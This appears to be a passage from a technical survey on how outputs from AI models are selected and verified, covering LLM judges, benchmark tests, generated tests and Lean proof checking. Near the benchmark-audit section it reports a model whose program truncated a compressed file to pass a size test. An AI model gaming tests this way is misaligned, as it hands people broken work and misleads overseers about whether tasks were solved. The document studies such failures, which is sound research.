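Kwok and colleagues found that repeating a judge's evaluations improved its accuracy modestly. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared attempts at tasks that an agent performs by typing computer commands. It ranked the successful attempt above the failed one 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% of the time when sixteen were averaged. If each evaluation had independently been right 74.7% of the time, a majority vote of fifteen would have been right about 98% of the time. Kwok and colleagues explain that averaging reduces the random variation in a judge's scores but not its bias.

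Repetition therefore makes a verdict more stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with the majority of 50 votes from the same judge. A single vote matched that majority 86.6% of the time, and it took about eleven votes to reach 95%. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had a model review 20 patches a second time. No verdict changed, so a third and fourth review would probably have added nothing.

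*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) confirms that different models also share many of their mistakes, so using a variety of judges helps less than one might hope. Another option is to ask the same judge different questions. Kwok and colleagues asked their judge separately whether an attempt met the requirements, produced the right kind of output and was free of error messages. Each question alone ranked the attempts correctly 75% to 76% of the time, and all three together did so 78.3% of the time, slightly more than sixteen repetitions achieved.

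### Showing the judge the rest of the code

A judge that sees only the issue and the patch lacks much of what a human reviewer would look at. For example, if a patch calls a function from another file, whether the patch works may depend on what that function does with an empty list, which the patch doesn't show.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the effect of this missing information on the patches from Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, with the same model as the judge. They kept the pool fixed, so coverage stayed at 79.2%, and changed only whether the judge could look at the project's code, known as the repository:

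| | Patches only | With the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that end in a tie | 32% | 33% |
| Right when it names a winner | 56% | 63% |
| Edge, counting a tie as half right | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Tasks solved | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Recovery | 24% | 40% |

This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a selector needs information, because the candidates were identical in both conditions. The gain is 13 tasks out of 500, and each judgement took considerably longer.

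The recovery figures imply that a single attempt is right about 63% of the time, but a random pick from the Qwen3.6-27B pool in the earlier table was right 66.4% of the time. The lower baseline makes the judge look better. Measured from 66.4%, the judge recovered about 5% of the possible gain without the repository, which is hardly better than choosing at random, and 25% with it. Access to the repository improved the result by 2.6 percentage points whichever baseline is used.

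*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a similar case outside programming, in which a judge missed an error in an answer but flagged it once it could also read the three passages the answer was supposed to be based on.

Other work on patches also suggests that the kind of evidence matters. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a judge trained to predict how a patch would perform in tests, without running them. Choosing among eight patches with this judge raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with about 59.5% for two earlier trained judges on the same task. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent wrote a checklist for each issue, and a judge used it to score 16 patches. Choosing by these scores solved 40.6% of the tasks with patches from one model and 54.2% with patches from another. Both results were about five percentage points higher than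 choosing by similarity to a patch that an agent had written.

But access to the code doesn't make a judge reliable. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models the repository and let them run commands, including tests of their own. The models reviewed 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites, of which 55 were wrong. The strongest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. The smallest, Haiku, accepted between 51% and 78%. Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at any effort setting, so its main problem was accepting wrong ones.

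These patches were a particularly hard test. Nearly all the wrong ones had passed SWE-bench Verified's own tests and failed only a stricter set, so they would have counted as correct in the fixed-pool experiment. For 32 of the 55, it is also doubtful whether the issue asks for what the stricter test checks, so some of the "mistakes" may have been reasonable decisions.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied patches that failed the benchmark's tests, using 250 of its tasks and 35 coding agents. The judges saw only the issue and the patch. For the typical agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. GPT-6 Sol was stricter in general, and also rejected 22% of the correct patches, compared with 10% and 13% for the other two.

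Li also found that, after allowing for differences between tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. If this holds in general, improving the generator increases coverage but makes selection harder, unless the judge improves too. A recovery rate measured on a small model's patches may then overestimate the rate for a larger model's.

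Results with stronger generators are consistent with this. On the three-model pools, Kwok and colleagues raised the average success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, which is 25% of the gain possible with perfect selection (84.4%), although their judge was an older model than the ones that wrote the patches. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that three parallel attempts followed by self-checking added 1.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and about 2 points on two related collections. These gains may also be small because three attempts left little to recover. The 78.3% with GPT-5.4 nano seems to be at the favourable end of what judges currently achieve on patches.

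### Critics that approve of everything

Sunkaraneni and colleagues got higher recovery on mathematics. They sampled eight answers per problem from small Qwen2.5 models and used Qwen3-1.7B, a slightly newer small model, as the judge. On the harder problems from MATH, the selector raised the success rate from 48.8% to 71.2%. Coverage was 75.0%, so recovery was 85%. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school word problems, recovery was 77%. The comparator's edge was 0.40 on MATH and 0.38 on GSM-Plus. It tied on fewer than a fifth of the correct-incorrect pairs and was right on at least 97% of the rest.

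Judging used 98% of all the tokens in these experiments, compared with 2.8% for the software patches. On MATH, the judge processed roughly fifty times as many tokens as the generator, more than enough to work out each problem itself. Part of the recovery may therefore reflect the judge's own ability to solve them.

The GSM-Plus results also show why the selector compares candidates in pairs instead of relying on critics. As the pool grew, the two methods diverged:

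| Candidates | Coverage | Majority vote | Critic only | Comparator only | Critic's top score is tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6% | 49.6% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 56% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 59.7% | 61.2% | 69.7% | 80% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 66.9% | 62.8% | 75.5% | 93% |

Measured against a random pick, which is right 49.1% of the time, the critic's recovery fell from 54% with two candidates to 40% with eight, while the comparator's stayed between 77% and 80%. With eight candidates, the critic did worse than a simple vote.

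The critic accepted 96% of the correct answers and rejected 65% of the incorrect ones, so it was of some use. But in a pool with four answers of each kind, it would typically approve all the correct ones and one or two of the incorrect ones, with no way to choose among the approved answers. A comparator has to look at the differences between two answers, and those often show which one contains the error.

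As a critic of software patches, Qwen3.6-27B accepted 94% of the correct ones and rejected only 4% of the incorrect ones. Its approval was therefore almost no evidence that a patch worked.

Ties can also come from the format of a judge's scores. Kwok and colleagues describe two attempts to speed up a database query, one of which lacked a proper check that the new query gave the same results. Their judge detected this but treated it as minor. When the judge scored each attempt with a whole number from 1 to 5, the scores tied in 88 of 100 trials, and the correct attempt scored higher in the other 12.

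Kwok and colleagues therefore averaged all the possible scores instead, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. With a finer scale of 20 steps, this removed the ties and ranked the correct attempt higher in 77 trials and the wrong one higher in the remaining 23. Over many tasks, it reduced the tie rate from about 27% to zero. The finer score preserves slight preferences that rounding would have discarded, but it gives the judge no new information about the candidates.

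### A harmful judge and an unnecessary one

A judge's preference helps only if it favours answers that meet the task's requirement. In CommonGen, a model has to write a sentence that uses every word on a list, such as "dog", "throw" and "catch". Sunkaraneni and colleagues sampled five sentences for each of 992 lists from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and used the same model as the judge. The first of the five sentences met the requirement 80.5% of the time, but the one chosen by critics and comparators met it only 73.0% of the time.

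Critics alone left the rate almost unchanged at 80.7%, so the comparators caused the damage. They probably chose the sentence that read best, even if it left out a word on the list. A short program that looks for those words would be a better check.

On other tasks, judging was merely wasteful. AlphaNLI involves choosing which of two explanations better fits a short story. On this task, the full selector raised the success rate from 86.2% to 86.3% but used 11 times as many tokens as a single answer.

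Judges did much better on Blocksworld, a puzzle that involves planning a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated five plans for each of 598 puzzles, and the first plan was correct for 59.5% of them. Choosing the most common plan raised this to 74.6%, and the full selector with critics and comparators reached 99.0%.

But a program can check a plan by following its moves and seeing where the blocks end up. A program that does this also reached 99.0% on the same plans. Generating and judging the plans used 113.7 million tokens, while generating them and running the plan checker used 18.1 million. Checking each plan as soon as the model wrote it, and stopping at the first one that worked, would have used 6.1 million.

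## Programs and their tests: execution as a certificate

A Blocksworld plan starts from one known arrangement of blocks, so a program can check the plan fully by simulating its moves. Programs are harder to check because most of them have to work on far more inputs than anyone can try. A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. If they match, the program is right on that input, but it may be wrong on others.

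*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an AI model had to add a command to a small programming language. The command overwrites the items of a list in a chosen order, such as backwards. The model's solution copied the new values across one at a time. It passed all the official tests, which always took the new values from a separate list. But if a user overwrites the list 10, 20, 30 with itself, backwards, the result is 10, 20, 10 instead of 30, 20, 10. This happens because the solution copies 10 into the last place, overwriting 30 before it can be copied into the first place.

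Tests still have an advantage over a judge's opinion, because a program that looks correct may persuade a judge, but its appearance doesn't affect its output. Passing a test is stronger evidence that a program is correct when fewer wrong programs also pass.

### The precision ceiling

Consider one problem, and let

- p be the probability that an attempt is correct,
- τ (the Greek letter tau) be the probability that the tests accept a correct program, and
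- f be the false positive rate, the probability that they accept an incorrect one.

The selector runs the tests on N programs and returns one that passed, picked at random. If none passed, it returns nothing, which we count as a failure. Iyengar derives an exact formula for how often the selector succeeds, assuming that attempts at the same problem are independent.

A single attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, whether correct or not, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The rest takes two steps:

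1. All N programs fail the tests with probability (1 − s)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.
2. Picking a passing program at random is the same as going through the pool in random order and taking the first one that passes. That program is correct with probability a/s, however many rejected programs came before it.

Multiplying the two gives

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

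As N grows, the expression in brackets approaches 1, so the success rate approaches the precision ceiling a/s, which is the share of accepted programs that are correct.

Take a hard problem with p = 0.01, and tests that accept every correct program (τ = 1) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05). Then a = 0.01, s = 0.0595 and the ceiling is about 17%:

| Programs sampled | Coverage | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
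|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 17% | 83% | almost 0% |

There are 99 wrong programs for every correct one, so even tests with a false positive rate of 5% pass more wrong programs than correct ones. Among 1,000 programs, about 10 are correct and 990 are wrong. About 50 of the wrong ones pass, so only about 10 of the 60 passing programs are correct.

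If f = 0, then a = s and the ceiling disappears. The success rate becomes 1 − (1 − τp)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows for any τ above zero. Tests that reject half of the correct programs then only double the number of attempts needed. If f is above zero, rejecting correct programs also lowers the ceiling. In the example, halving τ reduces it from 17% to 9%. But f is zero only if the tests catch every possible mistake, which a proof that the program is correct could guarantee but ordinary tests can't.

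The rarer correct programs are, the stricter the tests have to be. With p = 0.01, f must be about 1% for a ceiling of 50%, and 0.1% for a ceiling of 91%. With p = 0.5, the original f of 5% already gives a ceiling of 95%. The same tests can therefore be good enough for an easy problem but much too weak for one where only one attempt in a hundred is correct, and repeated sampling could help most on such hard problems.

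The ceiling matters less for small pools. Iyengar proves that false positives reduce the success rate by at most N × f, so with ten attempts and f = 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

The formula also implies that sampling can stop at the first program that passes. That program is correct with probability a/s, and drawing more programs won't improve on that. Iyengar simulated this stopping rule on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, using the example tests printed with each problem. The rule left 5% to 25% of the budget unused, and using the remainder on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

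### Do stronger models produce more false positives?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by sampling until a program passed its tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks that each have an original set of tests and a much larger extended set (about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval). They selected programs using the original tests, then used the extended tests to check whether those programs were correct.

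Some programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but the original tests contained no decimals. Another program failed when the list was empty, and a third was too slow on large inputs.

Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the single-attempt success rate of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. So even with unlimited attempts, these models could not match GPT-4o by generating programs until one passed these tests.

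Iyengar analysed the same HumanEval programs in 2026 and found what looks like the opposite, that wrong programs from more capable models passed the original tests more often. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between ability and this rate was 0.97. MBPP and the CodeContests example tests showed the same pattern.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different shares. Stroebl and colleagues measured how many of the passing programs were wrong, while Iyengar measured how many of the wrong programs passed. The first share also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes. Suppose that each model writes 1,000 programs, that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and that correct programs always pass:

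| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 150 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | about 14 | about 47 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

A wrong program from the strong model is about twenty times as likely to pass the tests as a wrong one from the weak model. This is probably because a weak model's mistakes often make a program fail on almost any input, while a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to affect only unusual inputs. Even so, a program that passes is more likely to be correct if it came from the strong model.

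Anyone with a program that passed should care about the share of passing programs that are wrong. The share of wrong programs that pass matters when a stronger model replaces the generator but the tests stay the same. Iyengar recommends evaluating the tests again in that case, because a false positive rate measured on the old model's programs may be far too low for the new model's.

### When a wrong program does harm

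So far, returning a wrong program has counted the same as returning nothing, but in practice it may be worse because somebody may use the program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a fixed penalty for each wrong one and counted no answer as zero, then looked for the number of attempts with the highest average score. Even with no penalty for making more attempts, the best number was often below 10. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number was at most five for all four models they compared, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

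Further attempts can do harm because a program that passes its tests is more likely to be wrong when the task is hard. A model usually solves an easy task within a few attempts, so the tasks still without a passing program are mostly hard ones.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified calculation based on measurements of Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the model solves these on 87% of attempts. It solves the hard ones on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the system samples until a program passes, 100 tasks lead on average to:

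| Attempts allowed | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Net value if a wrong one costs 1 | Net value if a wrong one costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 44.9 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 47.2 | 30.1 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 46.1 | 25.1 |
| Unlimited | 71.6 | 28.4 | 43.2 | 14.9 |

The second attempt adds 8.5 correct programs and 6.2 wrong ones, while the third adds 2.8 correct and 3.9 wrong. If a correct program earns 1 point, two attempts are best when a wrong program loses 1 point, and one attempt is best when it loses 2. The system shouldn't attempt the tasks at all when a wrong program loses 10.

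These numbers come from old models and short tasks. With some models, including Code Llama, wrong programs became more common only gradually, so more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. But a system that keeps sampling until something passes will always tend to make its later attempts on the tasks where a pass is the weakest evidence that the program is correct.

### How often benchmark tests accept wrong programs

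A benchmark is a set of tasks used to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues from the previous section, takes its tests from the developers who fixed the original faults. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files the developers changed along with their fix. Those tests check whether the known fix works, but nobody designed them to catch every way a different fix could be wrong.

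*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue in Django, a web framework, where a patch had to give a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the official fix converts it first. The official test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would fail with a password stored as a number.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to write stricter tests. The model first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then produced plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and wrote further tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents that the official tests had accepted, the stricter tests rejected 2,184 (20%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. UTBoost, an earlier project with the same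 aim, had caught only 105 of those patches, so estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong depend heavily on how thoroughly the patches are tested.

Some of the rejected patches may have been correct. Yu and colleagues checked their new tests by hand and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, they required details specific to the official fix. They corrected these tests before counting. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the share of tasks affected does not show what share of correct patches the tests rejected. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) adds that tests derived from the official fix may still require behaviour not mentioned in the issue.

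Yao and colleagues designed their audit to avoid this problem. For each program that had passed a benchmark's tests, they proceeded as follows:

1. A GPT-5.5 agent lists the requirements in the task description and looks for any that the program may violate.
2. It writes a test for each suspected violation. The test counts only if the official solution passes it and the program under audit fails it.
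3. A second agent compares the test with the task description, without using the official solution to infer requirements, and discards it if it checks something the task did not ask for.

The audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing programs, or 34%. The programs came from leading models of 2026, including versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rejection rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote new tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones.

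It would be easy to conclude that DeepSWE has the worst tests. But Yao and colleagues also report how many programs failed the official tests, which makes it possible to work out the other share, the one that Iyengar measured. If the audit's verdicts are right and the official tests rejected only wrong programs, the figures are:

| Benchmark | Attempts that are correct | Passing programs that are wrong | Wrong programs that pass |
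|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.4% | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 36.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 25.8% | 43.5% | 27% |

On each of the three benchmarks, about a quarter of the wrong programs pass the tests. The tests seem to be about equally strict, and passing is weaker evidence of correctness on DeepSWE mainly because its tasks are harder and more of the attempts are wrong. The comparison is rough, since different models attempted each benchmark.

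Anyone can rerun the tests the audit produced, but language models decided what each task required, so some of its verdicts may be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar audit, in which two of the paper's authors, who did not know the verdicts, checked 15 passing patches that language models had classified as wrong. One agreed in 10 cases and the other in 12. If Yao and colleagues' audit is about as accurate, the true share of wrong programs is lower than 34% but still substantial.

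For SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues estimate 20% and Yao and colleagues estimate 7.6%. They examined different patches, so the figures don't have to match, and part of the difference may also come from the standards they applied. When Yao and colleagues ran the SWE-ABS method on DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, their audit confirmed only half of its rejections.

Most wrong programs that pass seem to be genuine attempts that went wrong. Of 100 patches that Yu and colleagues read after their tests had rejected them, 47 had wrong logic and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. Some programs, however, pass a test by a shortcut that doesn't solve the task. Yao and colleagues describe a DeepSWE task that involved saving compressed data, where the official test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. One model's program cut the end off the file, according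 to a comment in its code, to force it to be smaller. The program passed, but the file was no longer valid compressed data.

Repeated sampling makes such shortcuts more of a problem. If one attempt in fifty passes by a shortcut and the rest fail, a system that samples until something passes will return the shortcut. Training that rewards a model for passing tests has the same problem, because a shortcut earns the same reward as a solution.

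Benchmark tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests that are too specific, and issue descriptions that allow several interpretations when the tests accept only one. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a later audit found 30% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken, and that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The post also describes tests that require the exact class names used in the official solution.

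A test like that makes τ almost zero in the formula. If a task doesn't mention the class name its test requires, almost no correct program will use that name, and any program that passes probably does so for another reason, such as the model having seen the official solution during training. Drawing more samples then produces more of these programs.

### Tests that the model writes itself

A benchmark supplies tests, but someone who asks for a new program often has none. The model can write some, but it may misunderstand the task the same way in the tests as in the program.

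Galanti and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, compressed to fit on small devices, and sampled 50 programs per task. One selector used tests supplied with the benchmark, and another used tests written by the model. The model's tests went through CodeT, a method that looks for groups of programs which behave alike and agree with many of the tests. Separate, hidden tests decided whether the selected program was correct:

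| Benchmark | One attempt | Selected with generated tests | Selected with given tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

Generated tests helped on every benchmark. On MBPP+ they helped nearly as much as the given tests, but on BigCodeBench they produced only a third of the gain. The BigCodeBench comparison somewhat favours the given tests. That benchmark has no separate example tests, so Galanti and colleagues split its tests into two parts, one for selecting programs and one for grading them. The given tests were therefore very similar to the grading tests.

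To find out where generated tests fall short, Galanti and colleagues define a program's test-outcome signature as the list of tests it passes and fails. Suppose a model writes ten programs and three tests, and the expected output of test 3 is wrong:

| Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Programs with this signature | Correct ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 4 | 0 |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 5 | 3 |
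| Fail | Pass | Fail | 1 | 0 |

Coverage is 100% here because the pool contains three correct programs. A selector that returns a program with the most passes always fails, since four programs make the same mistake as test 3. The best signature to choose is the second row, but the selector must then pick at random among five programs, of which three are correct, so it succeeds 60% of the time. This 60% is the signature bound, the highest success rate that any use of these test results could reach.

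The bound separates the loss due to the rule from the loss due to the tests. In the example, a better rule could raise the success rate from zero to 60%. The remaining 40 percentage points require better tests, because two wrong programs had the same test results as the correct ones.

With 500 programs per task, CodeT's success rate was 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points below the signature bound, depending on the benchmark, and the bound was 5.4 to 18.6 points below coverage. On some benchmarks, most clearly on BigCodeBench, uninformative tests therefore lowered the success rate more than poor use of the test results did. On LiveCodeBench, the largest loss still came from generation failures, which occurred on 57% of the tasks.

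### What makes a generated test useful

A generated test can fail in two ways. It may have a wrong expected output, so that correct programs fail it, or it may be so easy that wrong programs pass it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, define a rate for each:

- α is the probability that a generated test has a wrong expected output.
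- δ is the probability that a test has the right expected output and a given wrong program fails it. If the pool contains several wrong programs, δ is the rate for the one that is hardest to catch.

Suppose the selector returns the program that passes the most tests. A test adds 1 to a correct program's lead over a wrong program if only the correct one passes, which happens with probability at least δ. It subtracts 1 if only the wrong one passes, which requires a wrong expected output and so has probability at most α. The lead therefore grows by at least δ − α per test on average.

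If δ is larger than α and the tests are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the wrong program catches up after K tests. A pool of N programs that includes a correct one has at most N − 1 wrong ones, so

$$\text{probability of selecting a wrong program}\le (N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}.$$

With 16 programs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, keeping this below 5% takes 286 tests, or about 18 per program. Lowering δ to 0.15 raises the total to about 4,600 tests.

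The condition δ > α must hold for every wrong program in the pool. If no generated test catches a particular mistake, δ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, however many tests the model writes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' theorem about weak judges has a similar limitation, since it requires a positive edge on every pair of candidates.

Xu and colleagues trained a model to improve both rates. At first, the model received a reward for each test that agreed with a known correct solution, which reduces α. Later, to earn the reward, a test also had to catch one of the model's own recent wrong programs, which increases δ. Rewarding only agreement with the correct solution would have encouraged trivial tests.

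A model with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each problem in TACO, a collection of competitive programming problems. Before training, selecting a program with the model's own tests raised the success rate from 14.4% to 18.7%. After training, it raised the rate from 24.1% to 35.4%. The gain from selection grew from about 4 percentage points to about 11, although part of the increase may come from the trained model writing more correct programs to choose from. Adding the problems' public example tests raised the final figure to 39.4%, so the generated tests were not yet a full substitute for tests written by people.

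The training required problems with known solutions, but the model could write tests for new problems afterwards. It wrote each test for a particular program, an approach that Yao and colleagues also found useful in their audit. Tests that an agent wrote from the task and its official solution, before seeing any model's program, caught only 13% of the programs that the full audit rejected. When the agent also examined a few programs per task and ran its new tests on all the others, the share rose to 72%, at about 15% of the full audit's cost. However, about half of the programs this method rejected had passed the full audit.

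### Checking programs against one another

Programs can also provide evidence without any expected outputs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, then at least one of the programs is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a lower limit on a model's error rate. Let D be the probability that two sampled programs disagree on a typical input, and E the probability that one sampled program is wrong on it. A disagreement requires the first program to be wrong or the second to be wrong, so D is at most E + E, and

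$$E\ge\frac{D}{2}.$$

If two programs disagree on 30% of inputs, their error rates average at least 15%, and we can work this out without knowing the right outputs.

Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models and checked whether the programs' outputs disagreed. This detected 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, with no false alarms. Sampling fifty programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by 8 percentage points. The method misses tasks where all the programs produce the same wrong output.

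Disagreement between programs is a reason to withhold an answer or examine the problem more closely, but it doesn't show which program is right. If a task has several valid outputs, programs can disagree and all be correct.

Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, developed a way to choose between programs that disagree. In one of their examples, a program is given two strings and must replace each question mark in the first with a letter so that the first string contains the letters of the second in order. For "a?a" and "ab", the answer is "aba". GPT-4o wrote a correct program only 7% of the time, while 23% of its programs shared the same mistake. A vote among the programs would choose the mistake, and tests written by GPT-4o did not identify a correct program either.

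Their method has the model solve two related problems as well:

1. Some of the new programs list every valid answer to the puzzle. Others work backwards, starting from a completed string and listing every second string that could have led to it.
2. The system compares the two kinds of program. Every answer on the first program's list must lead back to the original second string, and the reverse must also hold. Two faulty programs are unlikely to match by accident, because listing answers and working backwards need quite different methods.
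3. If a pair matches, the system uses the list of valid answers to check the original programs. Here, it rejected the common mistake and selected a program from the correct 7%.

The puzzle can have several valid answers, so the system checks whether a program's answer is on the list instead of comparing programs directly.

Dai and colleagues tested the method with three models on LiveCodeBench and CodeElo, another collection of competitive programming problems. A program selected this way was 24% more likely to be correct than one selected using generated tests or the other methods they compared. They also proved that the method beats voting on average if a model's mistakes on the original problem don't tend to correspond to its mistakes on the related ones. That assumption is least safe when the model misunderstands the task, because it also writes the descriptions of the related problems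 and may repeat the misunderstanding there.

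## Formal proofs: the proof checker as a certificate

Tests leave most of a program's possible inputs untried, so a wrong program can pass. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and if it is written in a formal language, a computer can check each step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked this way, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

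A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to use Lean is its library, Mathlib. Mathlib holds many definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked, so new proofs can build on them.

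### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a formal statement and a proof. The theorem below is that 0 + n equals n for every natural number n (a whole number from 0 up):

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := rfl
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", the principle that everything equals itself. It works if the two sides become the same expression once Lean applies the definitions.

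The theorem is true, but Lean rejects this proof. Its definition of addition has two rules:

- m + 0 is m.
- m + (k + 1) is (m + k) + 1.

Both rules depend on the second number. In 0 + n, the second number is the unknown n, so neither rule applies and Lean can't turn 0 + n into n. The same one-word proof would have worked for n + 0 = n, because the first rule covers it.

A correct proof treats zero and the other numbers separately:

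```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | k + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus k)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every". If n is 0, the first rule turns 0 + 0 into 0, and `rfl` works. If n is k + 1, the second rule turns 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1. The proof then uses the theorem for the smaller number k, which gives 0 + k = k, and adds 1 to both sides. `Nat.succ` is the function that adds 1, and `congrArg` applies a function to both sides of an equation. Lean also checks that the theorem refers to itself only for smaller numbers, because otherwise a proof could assume what it was meant to show.

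Lean converts a written proof into a proof term, an expression that spells out every step. A small program called the kernel then works out what the term proves and compares this with the statement to be proved. The language model that wrote the proof and the commands that fill in routine steps may be unreliable, but their mistakes can't get a wrong proof accepted if the kernel is correct. So nobody needs to read a proof that has passed, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out.

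### Unlimited attempts

Suppose a model writes proofs of a fixed statement, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid. After 5,000 attempts, coverage is 99.3%, the same as for the generator that picked uniformly among 1,000 answers. The selector in that example was almost always wrong, but here the kernel rejects the 4,995 or so invalid proofs, so the system returns a valid proof 99.3% of the time and nothing otherwise.

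If the kernel has no bugs, it never accepts an invalid proof, so there is no precision ceiling. An extra attempt may waste time, but it can't displace a valid proof that the system already has.

In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' theorem about weak judges, a proof checker's kernel counts as a critic that catches every incorrect candidate (β = 1). Checking each candidate once therefore reduces the selection error to zero, whereas a weak judge could need thousands of votes.

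Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls Lean a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured what a system loses by relying on language-model judges instead. They used miniF2F-hard, a set of difficult, formally stated competition problems, with five candidate proofs per problem. The judges chose among the proofs without seeing which ones Lean accepted. At least one of the five proofs was valid for 32.3% of the problems, but the judges chose a valid proof for only 25.0%, missing more than a fifth of the problems they could have solved. Checking all five proofs in Lean would have found a valid one for each of the missed problems.

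A proof checker makes it practical to generate far more than anyone could read. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to show in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. OpenAI put its results into Lean. Computational Complexity reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related equations, held back one result because its Lean check had not finished.

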